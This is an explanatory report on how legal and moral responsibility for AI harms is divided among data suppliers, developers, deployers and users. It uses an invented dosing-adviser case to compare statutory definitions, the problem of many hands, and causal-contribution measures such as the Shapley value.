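# Dividing responsibility for AI harms among developers, deployers and users

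## The parties in an AI supply chain and the kinds of responsibility

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems rarely come from a single maker. One company trains a model, another builds a product on it, and somebody else acts on the product's output. An AI supply chain is the sequence of parties whose work goes into an AI system and its use. If the system's output leads to a person being injured, courts and lawmakers have to decide who was to blame, who should have prevented the injury and who pays for it. Dividing responsibility along a supply chain is a problem older than AI. Environmental accountants have rules for assigning greenhouse gas emissions to the firms that make, ship and sell a product. Philosophers speak of the problem of many hands when a group has caused a harm but no single member seems to meet the conditions for being responsible for it.

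The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review with over 100 expert contributors, concluded that it is uncertain whether existing law can deal adequately with harms from general-purpose AI (models that can do many kinds of task). Victims can already sue under tort law (the law of civil wrongs) and contract law. But they may struggle to trace a harm to a particular design choice, especially since several companies have usually contributed to the system and companies do not publish full information about how they manage risk.

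### Who is in the chain, and what each party knows

Suppliers of data and computing power are at the upstream end of the supply chain. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) lists them alongside model developers, hosting services, firms that adapt models and firms that build applications. A data supplier knows where its material came from and decides what to hand over, but it normally doesn't take part in training or see the finished product. Its material still affects what the model can do. Bengio and colleagues report research in which filtering the training data kept models from acquiring dangerous knowledge, for instance about biological threats.

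The developer trains the model and makes it available to others. It knows what data it used, what safety problems came up and how the model did in internal tests, and it keeps much of this private, sometimes for good reasons such as security. But it often doesn't know how the model will be used. Wang and colleagues contrast general models with older systems that had one task, such as scoring credit applications. The maker of a credit scorer often worked with its customer, and both could foresee most of what might go wrong. The maker of a general model cannot foresee many of its uses, and courts are reluctant to hold anyone liable for what they could not foresee. For example, people don't sue a telephone maker over a crime planned by phone.

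The telephone comparison has limits, and Wang and colleagues do not use it to excuse developers. Developers keep control over the core components and what they release, and there are so few developers that everyone downstream (towards the final user) depends on them. They can also foresee some uses better than others. A developer that knowingly licenses its model to a maker of medical software can foresee medical use well enough, even if it does not expect the particular mistake.

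The next party is the deployer, which builds the model into a service and offers it under its own name. There may be several deployers, in sequence or in parallel. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) observes that deployers are often smaller and less technically capable than developers, yet they fit the model to the setting where the harm occurs. The user then acts with or on the output. Users best understand their own purpose and the consequences of a failure, but they may not know about weaknesses that someone earlier in the chain has already found. They also tend to trust the system too much. In *AI Governance Roundtable #1*, a record of a discussion among people from industry, government and academia in Singapore, Norhashim attributes this to users' psychological distance from the controls. The last party is the person harmed, who may have had no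 part in developing, deploying or using the system.

Reed and colleagues give several reasons why knowledge of risks is not simply passed down the supply chain. Firms keep what they know confidential for commercial purposes. A firm may also be unaware that it has created a risk. And some risks arise only from the way one firm's component works with another's, so they stay hidden until the system is in use. A duty to disclose would help with secrecy but would do little about these interaction risks, because there is nothing to disclose until the components are combined.

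The parties also have different interests. In Norhashim's account, developers want to sell their models without being responsible for what deployers do with them, deployers want to avoid liability for factors they cannot control, and users want assurance that somebody protects them. Much of the argument between them is about which analogy fits the developer. A supplier of raw material is responsible for little beyond the general soundness of the model, whereas an injured person could trace a fault back through the production line to the maker of a component. The participants thought the choice should depend on how much design work the developer does and whether it alone knows the model's flaws. By those criteria, the developer of a closed model seems much more like a component maker. The case is weaker for an open model, because others can examine its inner workings.

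### The dosing case

One invented case serves as the example throughout. A developer licenses a general model to a software firm, the deployer, which uses it to build a dosage adviser and offers the adviser to doctors under the firm's own name. A self-employed doctor, the user, asks the adviser what dose to give, gets a wrong answer and follows it without checking. The patient is injured and loses $100,000.

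The doctor in this case is self-employed so that there is no hospital employer to consider. The AI adviser only makes recommendations, and the doctor makes the final decision. This is easier for regulators because, according to Reed and colleagues, responsibility stays where it was as long as the AI merely analyses and presents information. They add that people in this position may eventually stop using their own judgement and approve whatever the system suggests, as the doctor did here. If the software sent prescriptions straight to the pharmacy, the doctor would no longer provide even a nominal check.

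### The same words in different laws

Statutes assign duties to roles, but they define those roles differently. The EU's AI Act uses the terms "provider" and "deployer" (European Commission, *Article 3*). Its "deployer" is the party that uses a system in the course of its work, which in the dosing case means the doctor. Reed and colleagues call this unhelpful because it leaves no separate word for the firm in the middle that adapts a model to a specific purpose. They reserve "deployer" for that firm, and this report does the same except when discussing a particular law.

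American drafters define these roles differently. The US Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a bill that Senators Durbin and Hawley introduced, defines "deployer" broadly enough to cover both the firm that runs a system for others and the person who uses it, even at home. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) instead defines "developer" broadly, so a company that only sells or leases a system counts as a developer even if it wrote none of the code.

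| Law | Term | Whom it covers | In the dosing case |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, European Commission edition | provider | whoever develops a system or general-purpose model, or has one developed, and markets it under its own name | the developer, for the model; the software firm, for the adviser |
| AI Act, European Commission edition | deployer | whoever uses a system under its own authority, except privately | the doctor |
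| AI LEAD Act, US Senate | deployer | whoever uses or operates a system, for itself or for use by a third party | the software firm and the doctor |
| SB 26-189, Colorado General Assembly | developer | whoever develops, sells, leases or licenses a system for certain important decisions, or makes a component meant for one | the software firm; also the developer, if it meant the model for such use |

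The categories also overlap. The Senate bill defines a "developer" as anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies a system, so the software firm is probably both a developer and a deployer of the adviser. The Colorado entry only illustrates how the definition works, because a wrong dose would largely fall outside the act. The act's liability rules concern discrimination, and the Colorado General Assembly exempted medical devices under federal oversight, and health-care providers covered by the federal health privacy law, from most of the act's duties.

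Two of these laws have not yet taken full effect. In July 2026 the European Union amended the AI Act to postpone the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety legislation. The amendment did not change the definitions of "provider" and "deployer". Colorado's governor signed the state's act on 14 May 2026. According to *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, the act takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company x.AI delays it.

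### Four things that "responsible" can mean

Even when each party's role is clear, saying that the software firm "is responsible" for the patient's injury is ambiguous. *Unravelling responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four meanings of the word, adapting a scheme by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart.

The simplest kind of responsibility is having caused the harm. For Porter and colleagues, a party needs only to have been a cause, not the sole or most important one. They suggest testing whether the party's conduct was a necessary part of some set of conditions that were together sufficient for the outcome. Calling someone a cause in this sense does not imply blame, though people often take it that way. NHS England has advised those who investigate patient safety incidents to avoid the word "cause" because it is "strongly associated with blame and liability".

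A party deserves blame only if it caused the harm, could have acted otherwise, and was in a position to foresee the consequences. It must also have fallen short of a moral duty, or of the care and respect that people owe one another. In an AI supply chain, foresight is often the condition in doubt because each party sees little of what the others do.

A duty to prevent harm is another kind of responsibility. It exists before anything goes wrong, and even if nothing ever does. Such duties come with a role, may be moral or legal, and can be badly designed. Porter and colleagues say that any such duty should be clear, suit the context, be one the party can carry out with the support available, and not conflict with the party's other duties. A rule that doctors must independently recalculate every dose given by a tool bought to save time might fail the last two tests.

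The last kind of responsibility is owing payment, the part of legal liability that matters most to the patient. The other part is criminal punishment. An AI system cannot owe payment, since no legal system treats it as a person. Porter and colleagues think it cannot deserve blame either, because it cannot choose to act otherwise than it does. Philosophers have also given other reasons, such as its lack of consciousness or understanding. Only people and institutions, therefore, can deserve blame or owe payment.

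The four kinds of responsibility can fall on different parties in the same case. Suppose that in the dosing case, the developer's own tests had shown that the model makes errors with this drug, but the developer told nobody. The software firm tested its adviser thoroughly and found no problems. The doctor is insured, and the patient sues only the doctor. The developer, the software firm and the doctor all caused the injury. The developer deserves most of the blame because it knew about the errors, and the doctor deserves some for not checking the dose. The doctor had the duty to check this dose for this patient. The doctor's insurer pays the compensation, although it did not cause the injury, did nothing wrong and had no duty towards the patient's health.

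Porter and colleagues connect the meanings of responsibility more closely than this example does. In their scheme, causing the harm is necessary for both blame and liability, and breaching a legal duty is also necessary for liability, but neither condition is sufficient. The scheme covers parties' liability for their own wrongs, but someone else may end up paying, either through insurance or under the rule, which Porter and colleagues mention, that an employer is liable for the wrongs of its employees.

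Confusing the four kinds of responsibility can leave the person at the end of the chain liable for other people's errors. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona. The safety driver had been negligent and pleaded guilty to endangerment. Investigators had also documented engineering failures at Uber, but prosecutors did not charge the company, so the driver alone was held criminally liable. Porter and colleagues see the same danger for doctors who use AI tools that recommend treatments. The health service relies on the doctor as the last safeguard after a long series of decisions by others, and the doctor is often the easiest party to sue. The doctor may therefore bear the whole liability for an error that began in the software. Researchers call such a person a "liability sink". One proposal is that, until lawmakers revise product liability for AI, hospitals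 should use only tools that present information without making recommendations, which would keep the dosage adviser off the market.

### Negligence and strict liability

Which party has to pay depends heavily on which of two rules applies. Under negligence, a party is liable only if it took less care than the law required. In common-law countries such as England and the United States, the patient has to prove that the party owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused an injury of the kind the duty was meant to prevent.

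Under strict liability, a party is liable for a harm even if it took proper care. The injured person still has to show that the rule applies, which for a product usually means proving that it was defective and that the defect caused the injury.

If the software firm tested its adviser thoroughly, it has a good defence under negligence, and the patient's strongest claim is against the doctor who failed to check. If strict product liability covers the adviser and the wrong dose counts as a defect, thorough testing is no defence. The US Senate bill, for example, would hold a developer liable for a defective system even if it "exercised all possible care". The facts and each party's part in causing the injury are the same under both rules, and only who owes the patient compensation changes.

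Reed and colleagues argue that no single party should carry the full burden of regulation, because that party would then answer for matters outside its knowledge and control. They want each party's duties to depend on its contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm, with the professional user still primarily responsible. The argument is strong when applied to duties, since nobody can prevent what they can neither see nor influence. It is weaker when applied to payment, because a company can pay for a harm it did not foresee and may even be the party best able to afford it.

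Payment also seems easier to divide among the parties than the other three kinds of responsibility. A court can split $100,000 to the cent. But under the low bar that Porter and colleagues set for causation, a party either was a cause of the injury or was not, and two parties can each owe the same duty in full, such as a duty to check a dose. Blame seems to come in degrees, but one party's blame does not obviously shrink when another's grows. Which of the four kinds can be divided into shares, and by what rule?

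## The problem of many hands

Philosophers have disputed since 1980 whether many people can contribute to one harm without any of them deserving blame. If they can, a rule for dividing blame is useless in those cases.

### From public officials to software

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). He observed that so many officials contribute to the decisions of a modern state that it is difficult to hold any one of them morally responsible. He thought that the usual answers, blaming whoever is at the top of the hierarchy or blaming everyone collectively, distort the idea of responsibility. He believed that individual officials could still be held responsible, and preferred to ask what each one caused and whether they acted willingly, and then to examine their excuses one by one.

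Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, applied the idea to computing in 1996. She listed the problem of many hands as one of four barriers to accountability, along with treating software errors as unavoidable "bugs", blaming the computer, and licence terms under which software companies own a product but deny liability for it. In her analysis, the problem arises at several levels at once. No single person in a company makes all the development decisions, separate teams write separate parts of a program, programs depend on other programs, and the fault may lie in the hardware.

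Nissenbaum returned to the subject with Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*. Machine learning, in which a system derives its behaviour from data, adds more contributors. One group may choose the data, another the type of model, and a third may monitor the model in use. Smaller firms also build on models that large companies have trained, so a single component can itself be the work of many hands. Cooper and colleagues still regard tracing a harm through such a system as a solvable technical problem.

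In a 2015 book, Ibo van de Poel, Lambèr Royakkers and Sjoerd Zwart defined the problem more strictly. According to *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands*, a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, they define it as a case where "the collective can reasonably be held morally responsible for an outcome" but "none of the individuals can reasonably be held morally responsible for that outcome". The book describes a version of the problem for each of five meanings of responsibility, so there can be gaps in duties or payment as well as in blame.

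Van de Poel's stricter definition separates cases where no individual is to blame from cases where someone is to blame but the victim can't prove it. Suppose again that the developer's own tests had shown errors with the drug and that the developer told nobody. The developer is to blame even if the patient never learns of those tests. The patient lacks evidence, and a duty to disclose test results would help. On this definition, there is a problem of many hands only if someone with a complete record of the facts would still find no individual to blame.

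### The argument and its premises

The argument that such gaps exist has four premises:

1. A party deserves blame for a harm only if it contributed to the harm, knew or should have known what might follow, acted freely and did something wrong.
2. In a long supply chain, every party may fail to meet at least one of these conditions.
3. A party that fails to meet one of them does not deserve blame.
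4. The parties, taken together, nevertheless did wrong.

If all four hold, the group deserves blame that none of its members deserves. The dosing case can be used to test them, starting with the conditions for blame.

Contribution is the easiest condition to meet. Under the usual but-for test, an act is a cause of a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. The developer might reply that a rival would have licensed an equally faulty model to the software firm. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, rejects this excuse because each rival could use it in turn, and then nobody would be responsible. He adopts a modified test from the legal scholars H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, under which an act is a cause if it would have been necessary for the harm had no other sufficient act been present.

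The modified test also covers safeguards that fail together. Suppose the software firm left out a warning about high doses, and the doctor had switched off all warnings. Each can truthfully say that their own lapse made no difference. But the firm's omission would have mattered if the doctor had left the warnings on, and switching them off would have mattered if the firm had included the warning, so both contributed.

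van de Poel and Sand (2023), in *Responsibility beyond Control*, discuss a harder example, in which three people who do not know of each other each pour a chemical into a lake. Two portions are enough to poison it, so no one person's portion was needed. Most people would still hold all three responsible. Van de Poel and Sand suggest requiring only that there is some scenario in which the person's act would have made a difference, though they admit that this may be too lax.

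### Does ignorance excuse the developer?

Knowledge is more difficult, partly because philosophers disagree about how specific it has to be. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) describes one camp that requires people to foresee the kind of event that occurred, and another that only requires them to foresee that somebody might be harmed. The developer will nearly always have an excuse if it had to foresee a wrong dose of this drug, but rarely if it only had to foresee that a wrong medical answer might injure a patient. Thompson requires only general foresight, so an executive need not have expected a subordinate's particular mistake, as long as mistakes of that kind were probable.

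A developer may also have chosen not to find out. Suppose its managers cancelled a planned test on drug doses because a bad result would have delayed the licence, then released the model without knowing about the error. Most philosophers would not accept their ignorance as an excuse, since the managers are to blame for it. Holly Smith, a moral philosopher, called such a choice a "benighting act", meaning an act or omission that causes a person's own later ignorance. Blame for the injury can then be traced back to the cancelled test. Thompson likewise accepts ignorance as an excuse only if it was neither deliberate nor negligent.

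Some philosophers, including Michael Zimmerman and Gideon Rosen, take a stricter view. They argue that if people deserve blame only for what they know to be wrong, the same must apply to the earlier choice to cancel the test. On this view, managers who knew that cancelling it was wrong deserve blame, but managers who never thought about patients do not, unless their thoughtlessness resulted from a still earlier choice that they knew was wrong. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility*, these philosophers think that such knowing choices are rare or hard to identify, and conclude that people should revise most of their ordinary judgements of blame.

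Many philosophers see that conclusion as a reason to reject the strict view. Some hold that a person can deserve blame for a wrong without being aware of it, provided they were capable of becoming aware. A company with a safety team and a list of medical customers was surely capable of realising that it should test doses. A developer that knew it was wrong to look away has no excuse on either view, so the dispute is about the developer that was merely careless. On this point, negligence law conflicts with the strict view, because courts ask what care a reasonable party would have taken, regardless of what the defendant was thinking.

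### Pressure, and errors that everyone tolerates

Parties in a supply chain seldom act under compulsion in the strict sense, and the pressures on them may reduce their blame but seldom remove it. When officials say they had no choice, Thompson takes them to mean that they did not choose their options. The software firm may have had to launch before a competitor did, and the doctor may have had ten minutes for the patient. *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Buddeberg, 2026) includes similar excuses in its summary of the political theorist Iris Marion Young's work on exploitation: people plead ignorance, their employer's wishes, or their own powerlessness in a competitive market. Thompson asks what the party could still have done. The firm could have launched without the drugs it had not tested, and the doctor could have looked up the usual dose.

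The argument is strongest when every party met a standard that looked reasonable. In an invented example, the adviser recommends 10,000 doses a year, and the developer's model gets 1% of them, or 100, wrong. The developer accepts this rate because it expects deployers to filter the answers. The software firm's filter stops 50 of the errors, and the firm accepts this because it expects doctors to check every dose. The doctors have found the adviser almost always right, so they check only one dose in five. They catch 10 of the remaining 50 errors, and 40 patients get a wrong dose.

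Each party relied on the others to do more than they did. Cooper and colleagues describe how developers can use expected error rates to escape blame. If a developer has announced that its skin-cancer detector is right 94% of the time, it can present every wrong diagnosis as one of the errors it predicted. An individual misdiagnosis may involve no wrongdoing by anyone. But a party's reliance on others can be reasonable or unreasonable. A developer that never asked what its customers' filters could catch had little reason to rely on them. If it asked and received a credible but mistaken answer, it has a much better excuse.

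It remains to show that the group did wrong. In a passage in Quartz's *When a company does something wrong*, van de Poel and his co-authors explain that a group may be able to foresee a harm that none of its members could foresee alone. Suppose the developer knows that its model reads body weights as kilograms, and the software firm knows that many of its doctors enter pounds. By sharing what they know, the two companies could foresee an overdose that neither could foresee alone.

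This is convincing for a single company, whose departments can be expected to talk to each other, but less so for a supply chain. The book extends the idea of a collective to parties with no common aim, as long as they could reasonably be expected to organise to prevent a harm. A developer and a software firm that have signed a licence contract seem to qualify, but the developer and the doctor have probably never communicated. If nobody could have expected the parties to combine what they knew, it is doubtful that the group did wrong, and the injury looks more like an accident than a case of blame that cannot be assigned to anyone.

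### Machines that learn

Some philosophers think that AI creates a problem separate from that of many hands. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that the makers and operators of learning machines cannot fully predict what the machines will do, and so lack the control that blame requires. He called the result a "responsibility gap". This gap could arise even if one person built and ran the machine alone.

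*Uncovering the gap* (2025) argues that this gap is not a new problem. Depending on what kind of agency one grants to AI, it reduces either to the problem of many hands or to the older question of whether a collective can be responsible as a collective. The problem of many hands describes the dosage adviser more naturally. Porter and colleagues deny that an AI system can deserve blame, and Nissenbaum compared blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting, which leaves the people and companies around the system as the candidates for blame.

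Reducing the problem to one of many hands works less well when one person both builds and runs the machine. But that person knew the machine was unpredictable and chose to use it anyway. On Thompson's approach, their responsibility depends on whether harmful errors of some kind were likely and whether they took reasonable precautions. The same test applies to anyone who pleads ignorance. Machine learning gives people more to be ignorant about, and ignorance will sometimes be a good excuse, but it is not clearly a different excuse from the usual one.

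### Blaming the group

Some philosophers accept the gap and blame the group. *From Individual to Collective Responsibility* (2019) uses "autonomy thesis" for the claim that a group may be morally responsible for a harm even if its members are less responsible or not responsible at all. Philip Pettit has defended such cases under the name "problem of no hands". Braham and van Hees reply in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (2009) that such conclusions are "too quick" and result mainly from the method philosophers use.

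Another objection is that blaming organisations is unfair. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility*, some critics think that blaming groups violates principles of individual responsibility. Thompson points out that when an organisation takes the blame, its individual members suffer the consequences. He does not oppose sanctions against organisations, and thinks a fine can compensate and deter whether or not the organisation is a moral agent, but he objects to sanctioning only the organisation.

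Blaming the group only partly solves the problem in an AI supply chain. The developer and the software firm are companies that can make decisions collectively, and Porter and colleagues hold that institutions can deserve blame. If forty engineers at the developer each made a choice that looked harmless, the patient can blame the company. But the developer, the software firm and the doctor do not together form a company, so they have no shared management that could answer for the injury and no shared funds.

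### Why blame is not a fixed quantity

Michael Zimmerman argued in 1985 that the blame a party deserves depends on that party and its connection with the harm, and that other people's blame does not reduce it. He denied that responsibility is like a pie of fixed size, as talk of "sharing" it suggests, with each person's slice shrinking as more people join in.

The dosing case supports him. A developer that hid its test results did something seriously wrong, and it was just as wrong whether or not the doctor later checked the dose. If blame were a fixed total, the developer would deserve less of it when the doctor was careless too.

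*Who Is Responsible* argues for a more radical version of the claim. If a million people knowingly act together to cause a death, each by dropping a single grain of sand, then each is fully responsible for it, because otherwise the crime "disappears from accounting". The example depends on people knowingly acting together, which the parties in an AI supply chain seldom do. One can also object that someone whose act was only one of several necessary parts contributed less than someone who caused a harm alone, and may deserve less blame. Philosophers have proposed numerical measures of contribution for this purpose. But even if the objection is right, a party's lower figure reflects what that party did, not its share of a fixed total of responsibility.

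A party can therefore be more or less to blame without bearing a share of a fixed total. Thompson holds that a party either meets the threshold for causing a harm or doesn't, whereas knowledge and freedom can make it more or less responsible. Two parties may each be highly blameworthy, so their blame, expressed in percentages, could add up to more than 100. But the compensation needed is $100,000, the amount the patient lost, no matter how many parties are to blame.

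Zimmerman's claim answers the worry that each party's blame shrinks as a supply chain gets longer. It does not help if every party has a complete excuse, because then there is no blame to divide among them. His strict view of what someone must know to be blameworthy would make such excuses common.

### Assigning duties in advance

Thompson's later work accepts that some harms are out of proportion to anything that individuals did wrong. He therefore proposes that after a failure, an organisation should name particular people to oversee how it is set up and recommend changes. If they neglect this task, everyone will know whom to blame for the next failure. Thompson concedes that it is ironic to address the problem of many hands by involving more people. The overseers must also be both independent and well informed, which is difficult because the people who know an organisation best tend to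 have friends in it.

Following the political philosopher Robert Goodin, Van de Poel and Sand say that someone with a duty to "see to it" that a result comes about must make sure there is a process for achieving it, check from time to time that the process still works, and change it if it doesn't. They need not do the work themselves. The developer's licence could require the software firm to test the adviser on every drug it covers, and the developer could check that the firm has done so. Someone could also be assigned to find out how often doctors check the doses. In the example with 40 wrong doses, that person would have discovered that the firm's expectation was mistaken.

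A patient can be hurt even when a party carries out such a duty properly. Then perhaps nobody is to blame, and that is not unjust, but someone still has to bear the loss.

Engineers do not necessarily take on these duties unprompted. For *Dislocated accountabilities in the "AI supply chain"*, Widder and Nafus (2023) interviewed 27 AI engineers from industry, open-source projects and universities. The interviewees often did not think they had the power or ability to address the potential harms that responsible AI guidelines ask engineers to consider, or that doing so was their job. They built systems from ready-made modules, and some of the work of preventing harm went to low-status staff or was seen as the responsibility of people earlier or later in the supply chain. Twenty-seven interviews cannot establish how common this attitude is, but they show how the second premise of the argument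 can hold in ordinary work. Widder and Nafus criticise checklists that presuppose an engineer who can see and control everything. They recommend starting from each person's position and obligations to others, inside and outside the supply chain.

In 2023, Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh described an "accountability horizon" in algorithmic supply chains, a point beyond which a company cannot see who else is involved. A company could not carry out a duty to know about every use of its component past that point, but it could carry out a duty towards the next company in the chain.

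Custers, Lahmann and Scott (2025), in *From liability gaps to liability overlaps*, want overlapping duties. They observe that engineers tend to insist they only build the technology, while users insist they only use it as intended. Their remedy includes partial duties, such as a duty to report a problem without a duty to solve it. The doctor who notices strange doses would have to tell the software firm, even though only the firm or the developer could correct them. Custers and colleagues also suggest that the law could presume every party liable unless it proves that it owed no duty of care, though they acknowledge that this might discourage innovation. Thompson's warning that no one is likely to do anything if everyone is responsible suggests another danger. Overlapping duties probably work best if each party has its own task rather than only a share of a common one.

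A duty can also go to the wrong person and make that person a liability sink. Madeleine Clare Elish coined a related term, "moral crumple zone". AIhub explains that a person in this position absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the energy of a crash. AIhub adds that these people also correct many errors before anyone is hurt, and that the AI then gets the credit for being reliable. The 10 wrong doses that doctors caught in the example might never appear in the adviser's safety record. A regulator that looked only at that record could easily conclude that doctors have little to correct, and so require them to check every dose without giving them time to do it.

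## Measuring how much each party contributed

The parties' shares of blame need not add up to a fixed total, but their payments must add up to the patient's $100,000 loss. The but-for test determines only whether a party caused the injury, not whether it caused it more than another party did. The test therefore can't support the obvious rule of charging each party in proportion to how much it caused the injury.

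### Where the but-for test fails

In one version of the dosing case, the developer's model has a flaw with this drug, the software firm has left out a filter, and the doctor does not check the dose. Either the filter or the doctor's check alone would have blocked the wrong dose, so the injury required all three lapses. Each party is therefore a but-for cause of the whole injury, and the but-for test offers no way to rank them.

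Now suppose that the safeguards are linked. The filter would only have flagged the dose as suspicious, and the doctor could have spotted the error only by following up a flag. The flaw and either omission are then enough to cause the injury. Correcting one omission alone would not have prevented it, because the doctor would have ignored a flag, and without the filter there would have been no flag to follow up. The developer is therefore the only but-for cause.

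The test can even find no cause at all. In the lake example, three polluters each added a portion of a chemical, and any two portions were enough to poison the lake, so it would still have been poisoned if any one of them had not. Braham and van Hees, in *Degrees of Causation* (2009), prefer the NESS test ("necessary element of a sufficient set"), which is close to the test that Porter and colleagues suggest. Each polluter passes the NESS test because each portion was necessary to a pair that was enough to poison the lake. The software firm and the doctor also pass it in the case of linked safeguards.

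### Do causes come in degrees?

Braham and van Hees accept that a party either passes or fails the NESS test in any one set of conditions. But one party may be necessary in more sets than another, and these sets can be counted. With linked safeguards, three combinations of lapses are enough to cause the injury: all three together, the flaw with the missing filter, and the flaw with the missing check. The flaw is necessary in all three combinations and each omission in only one, so the shares are 3/5 for the flaw and 1/5 for each omission.

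In *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), the computer scientists Chockler and Halpern instead count how many other facts would have to change before the party's act became decisive. If that number is N, the party's degree of responsibility is 1/(N+1). A voter in a 6–5 election is already decisive and scores 1. In an 11–0 election, five others would have to switch first, so each voter scores 1/6. With linked safeguards, the developer scores 1, and the firm and the doctor score 1/2 each.

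Chockler and Halpern define blame separately, as the responsibility a party should have expected to bear given what it knew or ought to have known. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, but only one rifle has live bullets and nobody knows which. The marksman holding it has a responsibility of 1 for the death and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

Carolina Sartorio, a philosopher, denies that numbers like these measure causation. In *Causation Doesn't Come in Degrees* she imagines a bean dish in which any beans would do but only cilantro gives the right taste. The beans are the larger contribution, but the cilantro is harder to replace, and she sees no principled way to say which contributed more. The dosing case has the same conflict. The injury would not have happened without the model's flaw, but such flaws seldom hurt anyone because somebody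 usually catches them. The doctor who skipped the last check made the injury almost certain, but another doctor might have skipped it too.

Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*, distinguish being more of a cause from causing more. A firm that put most of the poison into a lake caused more of the pollution, so a court can charge it for that larger share without assuming that causation comes in degrees. The harm from an overdose cannot be divided into shares this way. For such harms, they would compare something else that comes in degrees, such as how negligent each party was. They also doubt that rival measures of causal contribution can be merged into one, citing the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem that no method of combining several rankings into a complete overall ranking can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions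 in every case.

*Degrees of Token Causality* (Illari, Lagnado and Kleinberg, 2026) replies that causation can come in degrees without having a single correct measure. It reviews experiments in which people rate each member of a team as less of a cause when more members did well enough to win alone, much as Chockler and Halpern's formula predicts. When an outcome requires two events, people also see the less probable one as the bigger cause. Jurors might therefore see a rare software failure as a bigger cause than an ordinary lapse by a doctor, even if the injury required both. Illari and colleagues still agree with the critics that degrees of causation cannot determine degrees of moral responsibility.

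This dispute matters less than it seems to when a court decides how much each party should pay. The court needs a rule that it can apply consistently, and such a rule can be fair even if it doesn't measure a real quantity. But its supporters then have to defend it by its properties, not by claiming that it measures how much each party really caused.

### The Shapley value

The best-known candidate comes from cooperative game theory, the mathematics of sharing what a group produces together. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule that economists have since applied to supply-chain emissions as well as to losses. Imagine adding the parties' lapses one at a time. A party's marginal contribution is the extra harm that appears when its lapse joins those already present. Its Shapley value is the average of its marginal contributions over all the orders in which the parties could be added. With n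 parties, and v(S) standing for the harm that the lapses of a group S would cause without the others, the share of party i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S that leaves out party i, and |S| is the number of parties in S. The first bracket is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

Three parties can be added in six orders. With separate safeguards, the injury occurs only when the last lapse is added. Each party comes last in two of the six orders, so each bears 1/3, or $33,333. With linked safeguards, the injury occurs as soon as the flaw and one omission are both present. In four orders, the flaw comes second or third and triggers the injury. In the other two, the flaw comes first and the next omission triggers the injury. The developer therefore bears 4/6, or $66,667, and the software firm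 and the doctor bear 1/6 each, or $16,667.

The table illustrates the measures by applying them to both versions. Each cell gives the results for the developer, the software firm and the doctor, in that order.

| Measure | Separate safeguards | Linked safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| But-for test | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Chockler and Halpern | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1/2, 1/2 |
| Braham and van Hees | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 3/5, 1/5, 1/5 |
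| Shapley value | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 |

Chockler and Halpern's scores add up to 3 in one version and 2 in the other. If Zimmerman is right that one party's blame does not reduce another's, this is not a flaw in a measure of blame. But a court that used the scores as payments would collect $300,000 or $200,000 for a loss of $100,000. Under each of the last two measures, the parties' shares add up to the whole loss, but with linked safeguards the two measures still give the developer shares that differ by $6,667.

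Additive measures raise their own problem of what to count. Braham and van Hees describe three firms that each dump a different toxin into a river, each dose enough to kill all the fish. Each firm has a third of the causal contribution. If one firm takes over another's business and dumps both toxins, its share under a count of firms is only half, rather than two-thirds, although the river receives the same toxins. Something similar would happen in the dosing case with separate safeguards if the developer bought the software firm. The merged company would pay $50,000 instead of $66,667, and the doctor would pay the difference.

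Braham and van Hees solve this by counting acts instead of firms. But what counts as a single act is not obvious. The patient's lawyer could divide the developer's flaw into three acts: using bad data, training poorly and omitting a test. If the injury required all three, the developer's share would rise from 1/3 to 3/5.

### Which fairness properties can hold together

Computer scientists have studied the same choice for groups of software agents. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) defines the total blame to be divided as the gap between the best result a group could have achieved and the result it did achieve. The paper restates a proof that the Shapley value is the only rule that distributes exactly the total, gives equal contributors equal shares, and bases each party's share only on its marginal contributions,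 never lowering the share when those contributions rise.

Braham and van Hees avoid the Shapley value because Shapley's original derivation assumed that the values for two separate situations add up when the situations are combined. They see no reason to expect this of causes, since combining two situations changes what causes what. The proof that Triantafyllou and colleagues use does not start from that assumption, which weakens the objection.

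It is mathematically impossible for one rule to distribute exactly the total blame, treat equal contributors equally, assign nothing to those who contributed nothing, and also guarantee that a party's blame never rises when it changes its behaviour in a way that improves the result. The Shapley value lacks the last property.

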